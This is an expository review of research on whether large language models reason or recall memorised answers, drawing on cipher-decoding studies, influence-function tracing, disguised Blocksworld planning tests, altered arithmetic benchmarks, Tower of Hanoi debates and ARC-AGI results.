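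McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 sentences to decode at every shift from 1 to 25. Each prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences correctly at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3% at every other shift. At a shift of 8, it decoded "But this time, there may also be another reason" as "Say what you, think and then be silent." The researchers found the same pattern in other tasks:

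| Task for GPT-4 | Common version | Rarer version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Making a word from a list of words | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Calculating a linear function | (9/5)x + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Descending order: 80% | Ascending order: 82% |

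The tasks in the last two rows differ in how rare the reversed version is. In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order", while "descending order" was only 1.5 times as common as "ascending order". GPT-4 had trouble only with the rare reversed version, so reversing an order is not difficult for it in itself.

These results fit the retrieval account, but other results in the same paper fit the completion account better. With the shift fixed at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences but only 13% of unlikely strings of words. When it made mistakes, it often replaced an odd word with a more common one, such as the invented name "Annathon" with "Annabeth". Accuracy at reversing the order of a list of words, which requires no knowledge of ciphers, fell from 97% for likely answers to 53% for unlikely ones.

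McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output explains the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. If a model could decode perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second would not matter. But if the model is unsure, and the coded text fits the right word nine times as well as a wrong word that is 100 times as common, the odds of the right word against the wrong one are 9 to 100. A good predictor will then choose the wrong word. Pretraining rewarded the model for choosing this way, even though how common a word is should be irrelevant to this task.

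#### What changes when the model writes out its steps

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words written in shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Without a chain of thought, its accuracy was zero at most shifts. When it decoded the words one letter at a time, its average accuracy over all shifts rose to 32%. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic that decoding requires.

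Accuracy mostly fell as the shift grew, then rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. This makes sense if the model was counting letters, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. A shift of 13 requires the most counting in either direction, yet accuracy jumped there, which suggests that the model remembered this cipher from its training text. Accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer was as text. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns. A learned procedure, memory and a bias towards likely text therefore all affected the same task.

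*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports similar results with GPT-4o. When allowed to write freely, the model decoded every ordinary English text in a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3, but only 28% of nonsense texts. Musawi and Lu attribute this to contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, and suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look in this cipher. A bias towards likely text would also explain the gap.

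Another of their results suggests that GPT-4o can state the full substitution rule and still fail to apply it. When they asked it for a table of letter substitutions followed by the answer, nearly all the tables were in a usable format, and every usable table was correct. Yet at a shift of 9, only 2% of the final texts were right.

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained further with reinforcement learning to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 did almost as well on the rare versions of five tasks as on the common ones. The gap between them returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i". o1 also used far more tokens on some rare versions, even when its accuracy was the same. It still had a large bias towards likely answers, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the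 least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

Prompts can also narrow the gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts spelling out a strategy for the task helped most on the less common shifts. The paper suggests that the models had been mishandling the step from one end of the alphabet to the other, which recalling a stored answer would not require.

A link between a task's frequency in training and a model's accuracy on it doesn't prove that the model is recalling answers. Training adjusts the weights more often on common tasks, so a learned procedure should also work better on them. The link also doesn't prove that a rare task is beyond the model. McCoy and colleagues explicitly claim only that some tasks are harder for LLMs than others. To find out where an answer came from, researchers need to connect it to particular documents.

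### Tracing an answer to its documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which training documents had made a model's answers more likely. They used influence functions, which estimate from the finished model how much the probability of each answer would change if one document were deleted and the model trained again from scratch. Measuring this directly would be impractical because it would mean retraining the model for each of millions of documents.

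#### How influence functions work

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss J(θ). Now give one document x slightly more importance, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε × L(x, θ) instead, where L is the loss on that document and ε is a tiny number. At the new minimum the slope must be zero:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(x, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the weights move:

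H × dθ/dε + ∇L(x, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ)

Here, ∇L(x, θ) records how the document's loss changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, records the curvature of the average loss, which determines how strongly the rest of the training data holds each weight in place. If f is the log-probability of the model's answer, the document's influence on that answer is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

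Suppose a model has one weight, and raising it lowers the document's loss at a rate of 3, with a curvature of 2, and increases the answer's log-probability at a rate of 0.4. Extra emphasis on the document then raises the weight at a rate of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, so the influence score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely, and a negative score means the opposite.

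A model with 35 billion weights has a Hessian with more than 10²¹ entries, so Ruis and colleagues had to approximate it. Their method treats the layers as independent and covers only the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each position in the text separately. It ignores changes to attention, which moves information between positions. They also divided each score by the answer's information content, −log p, to compare answers of different lengths.

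To check the method on a smaller problem, the researchers removed influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

#### What lay behind facts and calculations

The study used two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Both calculated the slope of a line between two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. The researchers then scored 5 million 512-token documents sampled from the pretraining data.

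The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though they also counted cases where the steps were spread across separate documents.

For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that explained how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) for any two points. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. The overlap mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the slope questions but required no reasoning.

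The models also relied less on each individual document when calculating than when stating facts, and this difference was clearer in the larger model. Code was unusually common among the documents that most influenced reasoning, whether positively or negatively.

The missing answers are stronger evidence for arithmetic than for the other tasks. The researchers searched part of the sample and found solution steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. The model had evidently seen these steps but not relied much on them. For slopes and equations, the same search found only three such steps, so the answers may have been missing from the top documents because they were rare in the sample.

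Ruis and colleagues consider a more serious alternative, that the models might rely on a few rare documents missing from the sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They think this is unlikely because the top documents were so relevant and had such similar effects across questions. However, they had expected influence to be concentrated in fewer documents for facts than for reasoning, and in the larger model they found the opposite. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but say noise could also explain the result.

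They describe their results as "evidence, and not proof", and they did not trace the effects of fine-tuning. Still, the results are strong evidence against the idea that these models find stored solutions to simple sums. They are weaker evidence against Chollet's version of the retrieval account, in which LLMs store small programs and apply them to new numbers. The mathematical problems were at most new instances of familiar types, and the study did not test whether a model can combine methods from different tasks.

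Influence scores are estimates, so a firmer test is to change the training data and measure the effect. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before training them on language, code or mathematics, and the models learned better from the later data. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), different kinds of procedural data improved different algorithmic skills. Procedural data contains no facts about the world, so the benefit must come from something more general than stored answers.

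### Writing in order to remember

Models cannot always easily recall facts they have stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without a chain of thought. Most of the questions were simple factual ones that require no working out, and the models could not use a search engine.

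The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. A chain of thought raised this score for every model on both sets of questions, sometimes nearly doubling it. Accuracy on a single attempt also improved, which matters because a high pass@100 can partly reflect lucky guesses, for example when the answer is a year. Further experiments showed two reasons for the gain.

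First, extra tokens give the model more computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without a chain of thought to 26.2% with this filler. A single "Let me think." helped less, and very long filler was counterproductive.

Second, related facts help the model recall the one it needs. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but got it right when it listed the kings in order in a chain of thought. The researchers extracted the facts from such chains, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest in a prompt with the chain of thought turned off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k that the chain of thought had produced, while meaningless text of similar length recovered much less.

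Completing text can help a model retrieve what it has stored. The model writes a likely continuation, which then serves as a better cue than the question alone. A wrong answer to a direct question therefore doesn't show that the fact is missing from the weights.

The same process can spread errors, because the model may invent the facts it uses as cues. On one set of questions, 71.1% of chains containing only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of chains containing at least one false fact. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different chains for the same question. They estimated that selecting only chains with correct facts would raise accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8% on that set, and from 27.9% to 31.3% on the other.

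## Familiar problems with altered wording, numbers or rules

Tracing an answer to particular documents requires a model's weights and training text, which the companies behind the best-known models don't publish. An easier test needs only the model's answers. Researchers take a problem that models can solve, change its wording, its numbers or one of its rules without changing the reasoning required, and measure how far accuracy falls.

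Altering a problem also deals with contamination. If the alteration is new, the altered question can't have been in the model's training data, even if the original and its answer were.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 familiar problems. If it recalled all 80 answers and the alteration makes them useless, it should do no better than guessing on the altered problems, which means solving almost none if each answer is a plan with many steps. If it used a procedure that doesn't depend on the altered feature, it should still solve about 80. The completion account doesn't predict a specific number. Most real results fall between zero and 80, and they are hard to interpret because the altered problems may also be more difficult.

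### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in planning research. The task is to turn one arrangement of blocks into another by moving one block at a time, either to the table or onto another block. A block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a set of planning tests for LLMs that includes 600 Blocksworld puzzles. The prompts state all the rules, but words such as "block" and "stack" also connect the puzzle to what a model has read about stacking things. To remove this help, *PlanBench* includes versions with different names. Mystery Blocksworld uses misleading words, and another version uses random strings such as "wio5amhq7814n006". A conventional planning program ignores what names mean, so it treats all the versions alike.

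Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, give an example of the same puzzle in both wordings:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Blue is on orange. Red, orange and yellow are on the table. Red, blue and yellow are clear. The hand is empty. | b craves c. Planet a, c and d. Province a, b and d. Harmony. |
| **Goal** | Orange is on blue. | c craves b. |
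| **Step 1** | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| **Step 2** | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| **Step 3** | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| **Step 4** | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

The Mystery prompt gives each action's requirements and effects. The model can "attack" an object only if the object has "province" and "planet" and there is "harmony". These conditions correspond to the rule that a hand can pick up a block only if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty.

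Early models did badly even when the puzzles used ordinary names. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 solved 1% of these puzzles and GPT-4 solved 34%, with one worked example in the prompt. GPT-4's score fell to 4% on the Mystery version, which replaced the names with misleading words, and to 2% when random strings replaced them. Since random strings were no easier than misleading words, false associations were probably not the main problem. GPT-4 seems to have relied on the meaning of the ordinary names.

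Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report that GPT-4 did little better when it was told what each Mystery term meant in terms of blocks, solving only 10% of the puzzles. If it could have translated each puzzle, solved it and translated the plan back, it should have come close to the 34% it scored on the ordinary version.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, reports that 39 of 50 people produced a valid plan for a plain Blocksworld puzzle. It gives no human figure for Mystery, but people tend to reason worse without a familiar setting. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, most people fail to work out which cards would test a rule about letters and numbers, but most succeed when the rule is about the legal drinking age. Some drop in performance is therefore compatible with real reasoning, but GPT-4's score fell nearly to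 zero.

#### From o1 to the newest models tested

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did much better, solving 98% of the plain puzzles and 53% of the Mystery ones. Mystery Blocksworld had been public for two years by then and might have entered the training data, so Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati also generated a new disguise from random strings. o1-preview solved 37% of these puzzles. In a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it also solved 52% of delivery puzzles disguised in the same way.

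Kambhampati's group had described earlier LLMs as approximate retrievers, but called o1 an approximate reasoner. Even so, o1-preview solved only 24% of plain puzzles that needed 20 to 40 steps. The group also made 100 puzzles impossible by changing their goals. o1-preview identified 27 of these as unsolvable, but wrote full plans for 54, which were necessarily wrong.

These figures are now out of date. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, with up to 477 blocks, and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. In the disguised versions, they replaced the names of all objects, actions and facts with random strings. A program checked every plan. They have since updated the paper with 2026 models.

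| Model | Plain | Disguised | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PlanBench Blocksworld, 600 puzzles, misleading words* | | | |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 87% |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 46% |
| *Corrêa and colleagues, 360 tasks, random strings* | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

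The strongest conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 tasks in each version, with up to 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore nearly matched it without help from the meaning of the names, but used far more computation.

In its chains of thought, Gemini consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but it never identified the other four. The number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success depended on recognising a familiar puzzle, the drop should have been far larger in the domains it didn't recognise. A model may recognise something without writing it down, but this is still good evidence against simple recall.

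Gemini also wrote many more tokens on the disguised tasks, as one would expect if it had to work out more for itself. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the goal. Gemini probably learned this well-known method from text, but applying it correctly to a newly generated arrangement with meaningless names still means solving a new instance.

Not all models tested in 2026 are so robust. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested the older Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles with an increasing share of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The model solved 27 with the original names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 and then 15 with larger shares replaced, and 16 with all of them replaced. The sample is too small to show the exact shape of the decline. The model never declined to answer, and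 the extra failures came from malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. This fits the completion account's prediction that a model keeps producing plausible text when it can't solve the problem.

### Changing the rule

Renaming changes only the names in the solution. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) instead changed a rule, so that the usual answer would often be wrong.

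One of their 11 tasks was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 47 = 82. In base 9, 5 + 7 makes one nine with three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1, which gives 83. The method is the same, but stored sums from ordinary arithmetic will mislead a model. Other tasks used a version of the Python programming language that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, a chess opening with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords on a guitar with one or two strings retuned.

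A model might fail simply because it ignored the changed rule, so Wu and colleagues added easier questions to check for this. For example, they asked which number follows a given one in base 9. A model that understands the notation should say that 20 follows 18.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on familiar tasks and altered versions of them. The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. In arithmetic, they tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions.

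This conclusion is reasonable, but a model whose ability is "tied to the usual conditions" isn't necessarily recalling whole answers. Its performance can also fall because it uses a general procedure with some well-practised parts that no longer apply. Similarly, a guitarist who knows how chords work will still make mistakes on a retuned guitar, because years of practice have made the usual finger positions automatic.

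### New numbers in school arithmetic

OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, in 2021, and it soon became a standard test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems without using an LLM. They matched this new set, GSM1k, to the original in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems people could solve. A model that had only memorised GSM8K's answers should have failed nearly all the new problems.

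The largest fall in score from GSM8K to the new problems was about 8 percentage points, and the leading models lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to lose more, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that memorisation explains some of the fall. With about 1,200 problems in each set, chance alone can produce a gap of around 3 points, so many of the smaller falls are weak evidence of a real difference. The largest fall among dozens of models probably also overstates the true effect for that model.

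For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Most models did worse on these than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's score fell by less than a point, while some small models' scores fell by several.

Each model's score also varied across the 50 sets, which the Apple researchers took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues criticised this in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), because scores on short tests vary anyway. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of

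√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

Luck alone could easily produce a 10-point gap between the best and worst scores on 50 such sets. For any one model, a small fall from its single score on the 100 originals is therefore weak evidence of a real decline. Falls in nearly all the models are harder to attribute to luck, but the critics pointed out that the templates often produced larger numbers than the originals, so a model could do worse because the arithmetic was harder rather than because the question was unfamiliar.

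The most striking falls in accuracy came from adding an irrelevant detail. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and got 185. On such problems, o1-preview lost about 17 points and the small model Phi-3-mini lost about 65, which is much too large a fall to be chance. These results fit the completion account well, because nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using all of them is the likely continuation. But a pupil might make the same mistake, assuming the teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. The detail can change how a reader interprets the question, so these problems don't test only arithmetic.

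### Longer versions of the same puzzle

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, lengthened four puzzles without changing their rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 and eight need 255.

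Reasoning models did better than ordinary LLMs on puzzles of medium length, but the accuracy of both fell to near zero on long ones. As the puzzles approached the length at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they had not reached their token limit.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it embarrassing that such models can't reliably solve a puzzle that a computer program solved in 1957. He reports that Claude was right less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. Mirzadeh told him that putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the method, not just recalling or discovering it.

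Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listing the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that the models hit output-length limits and sometimes cut their answers short, writing that the pattern continued. This can explain only some of the failures. At roughly ten tokens per move, the final list of moves would exceed the 64,000-token limit at about 13 discs, but eight discs need only about 2,500 tokens.

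Random slips don't explain the collapse either. If a model completes 127 moves without a mistake 80% of the time, the same error rate per move should give it about a 64% chance of completing 255. A fall to almost zero suggests that something else went wrong, such as losing track of the discs or not writing out the full list.

Lawsen's most damaging objection was about another puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple researchers counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but this objection was correct. Models also failed smaller versions of the puzzle that do have solutions, and the objection doesn't apply to those.

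Lawsen also found that models could write a correct program for the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi instead of listing the moves. But such programs are common on the web, so this shows memory at least as much as reasoning.

Marcus concedes, without citing a study, that many people also fail with eight discs, but he argues that an artificial general intelligence should be as reliable as a calculator. That may be a fair standard for such a system, but it doesn't help decide whether LLMs reason or recall. A person who understands the method can still lose their place in a list of 255 moves, so failing doesn't prove that a solver lacks the method.

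The results only partly fit the retrieval account. The Tower of Hanoi is one of the most written-about puzzles in computer science, yet models that must have seen its solution many times still failed on long versions. However, models that could make around 100 correct Hanoi moves failed on a river crossing that needs only 11. This looks like an effect of familiarity, since larger river puzzles are rare online, but choosing the next move is also harder in the river puzzle.

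The claim about length no longer holds for later models, at least in planning. Corrêa and colleagues report several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. By comparison, the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves. The elevator plan shows that a model can produce a very long sequence of actions without an error, but it is repetitive, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5 could solve every kind of long puzzle.

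### Rewritten code tests in 2026

*RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to software. The researchers took test functions from public Python projects, hid the expected result of a calculation, and asked models to predict it from code spread across several files. For example, one test creates a map of surface temperatures with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes and checks that its dimensions are (90, 180, 1). Because a model might have seen the original tests in training, the researchers had an LLM write new inputs and ran the code to get the new answers.

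When the prompt included the relevant files, all seven models did worse on the rewritten tests, with accuracy falling by 3.0 to 8.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate, fell from 69.1% to 65.0%, and GPT-4.1 Mini from 66.6% to 58.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models partly relied on memorisation. None of the seven was a leading model by the time the paper came out in July 2026.

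The rewritten tests could simply be harder, which weakens this conclusion. The researchers told the rewriting tool to design a "more complex" test case, including unusual inputs and different types of data. In one rewritten test, the input contained invalid attributes, so predicting the result meant following a part of the code that the original test may never have reached.

The falls were also smaller when a search program chose the files for the prompt and missed some that mattered. With 10,000 tokens of these files, no model's score fell by more than 2.5 points, and one rose slightly. If memorisation alone caused the falls, they should have been at least as large as before, because a memorised answer is just as available when a file is missing, and more useful. Extra difficulty explains the pattern better, since it matters most when the model has all the code it needs to work out the answer.

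### Two readings of a smaller fall

Altering familiar problems lowers recent models' scores much less than it lowers GPT-4's. This may be because the newer models trained on a wider range of text, including published versions of altered problems, problems in base 9 and large numbers of computer-generated puzzles, so the problems researchers alter would still resemble the training data. Or the newer models may have learned more general procedures that don't depend on the usual names and numbers. Companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to tell which explanation is correct.

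The explanations also overlap. If a model trains on thousands of puzzles with different random names, memorising the names does not help, and the easiest way to reduce its errors may be to learn a procedure that ignores them. Wider data would then have produced a more general procedure. Researchers still disagree about how far the procedure extends beyond the kinds of change in the training data.

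Researchers could measure this by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their data includes renamed planning puzzles, then testing both on changes that neither has seen, such as a new rule for moving blocks or an invented number system. If the copy trained on renamed puzzles does better only on puzzles of that kind, it has learned to handle one more kind of familiar problem. If it also does better on the unseen changes, it has learned something more general.

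With a commercial model, researchers can only approximate this by inventing a new kind of change after its training has ended. They should vary the problem's unfamiliarity separately from the number of steps it takes, because a model that retrieves answers should make more errors on unfamiliar problems, while one that has learned a procedure should make more errors on long ones. Corrêa and colleagues come closest to such a test by separating the domains that Gemini recognised from those it didn't, and their result favours a general procedure for planning. However, they used a well-known planning language and domains, so even the disguised tasks were new instances of problems researchers have studied for decades.

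## ARC-AGI, puzzles designed so that memory does not help

Disguising an old puzzle shows how much a model depends on familiar wording, but the puzzle's rules stay the same. François Chollet instead wrote puzzles with new rules. He gave his reasons in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much it has practised, and how hard it is to generalise from that practice to the new tasks.

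On this definition, a high level of skill is weak evidence of intelligence. If two pupils get the same mark, one after ten hours of study and the other after a thousand, they are equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently. A Go program that has practised on millions of games resembles the second pupil. It may beat every human player and still be unable to learn a new board game in an afternoon.

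A fair test therefore needs tasks that nobody has practised and that require little background knowledge. Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves.

### Grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. In a typical puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and the second grid is the same except that every black area the lines fully enclose is yellow. The solver has to notice that an area stays black if the line around it has a gap. A language model receives the grids as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour.

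People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes.

Enclosing an area and filling it in are both familiar ideas, so a rule like this is a small new combination rather than a new concept. It still tests Chollet's claim that a model on its own can't build a new program out of known parts.

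### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

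A well-known game wouldn't work as a test of learning. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, a model has read about Pokémon in training, so its play mixes learning with recall. The ARC-AGI-3 designers therefore avoided similarities with existing games and also compared their own games with each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. A stored program for one game should therefore be little help with another, although this check covers only the designers' own games.

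The score for each level depends on how many moves the model makes compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human moves ÷ model's moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The software stops a model at about five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, and beating the baseline earns a small bonus. A model that finishes every level with 26% more moves than the baseline scores 63%, so the total isn't the percentage of levels finished.

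Only moves count, so a model can consider thousands of possibilities before each one at no cost to its score.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if as few as two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. The Decoder reported that people averaged 60% on ARC-AGI-2, although a panel of people together solved every puzzle.

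### From near zero to near perfect

ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, tests models on puzzles it keeps hidden from the public. The table gives some of the main results, including the latest ones ARC Prize lists. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
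| **ARC-AGI-1** | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| **ARC-AGI-3** | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
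| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The best score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was originally 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline was then the second-best of the ten players. ARC Prize later switched to a player nearer the middle of those who finished, and the best score on its revised list is 0.50%.

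The low starting scores are partly a result of how ARC Prize chooses its tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers look for tasks that people can do and current models can't, the first scores will be low no matter why the models fail, so the speed of later improvement is more informative.

### Reasoning, search and practice

Long chains of thought brought the first big jump in scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, but these scores were for hidden puzzles.

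A chain of thought is still completion, but it can also work as a search. The model can generate a rule, check it against the second pair of grids, and try another if it fails. That would explain why extra computation helped, and why each further point took so much more of it.

A program outside the model can run the search too. The example pairs make this easy, because the program can apply a proposed rule to the first grid in each pair and compare the result with the second. ARC Prize calls this repeated proposing and checking a refinement loop. In late 2025, ARC Prize reported that a loop built by the company Poetiq around Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at $30 per puzzle. The best commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle.

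Search can also solve some puzzles without a language model. The winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, tried combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. GPT-4o, answering directly, later solved 5% of a different hidden set. Search and direct completion were both weak alone. In a combined system, the language model mainly suggests rules worth trying. It draws on its training to suggest them, and the system then checks them against the puzzle's examples without relying on that training.

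Training on similar puzzles is closer to retrieval. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) lists several public tools that generate new puzzles like the official ones. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with a score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model with only 4 billion weights. The team used generated puzzles and test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's own examples before the model answers.

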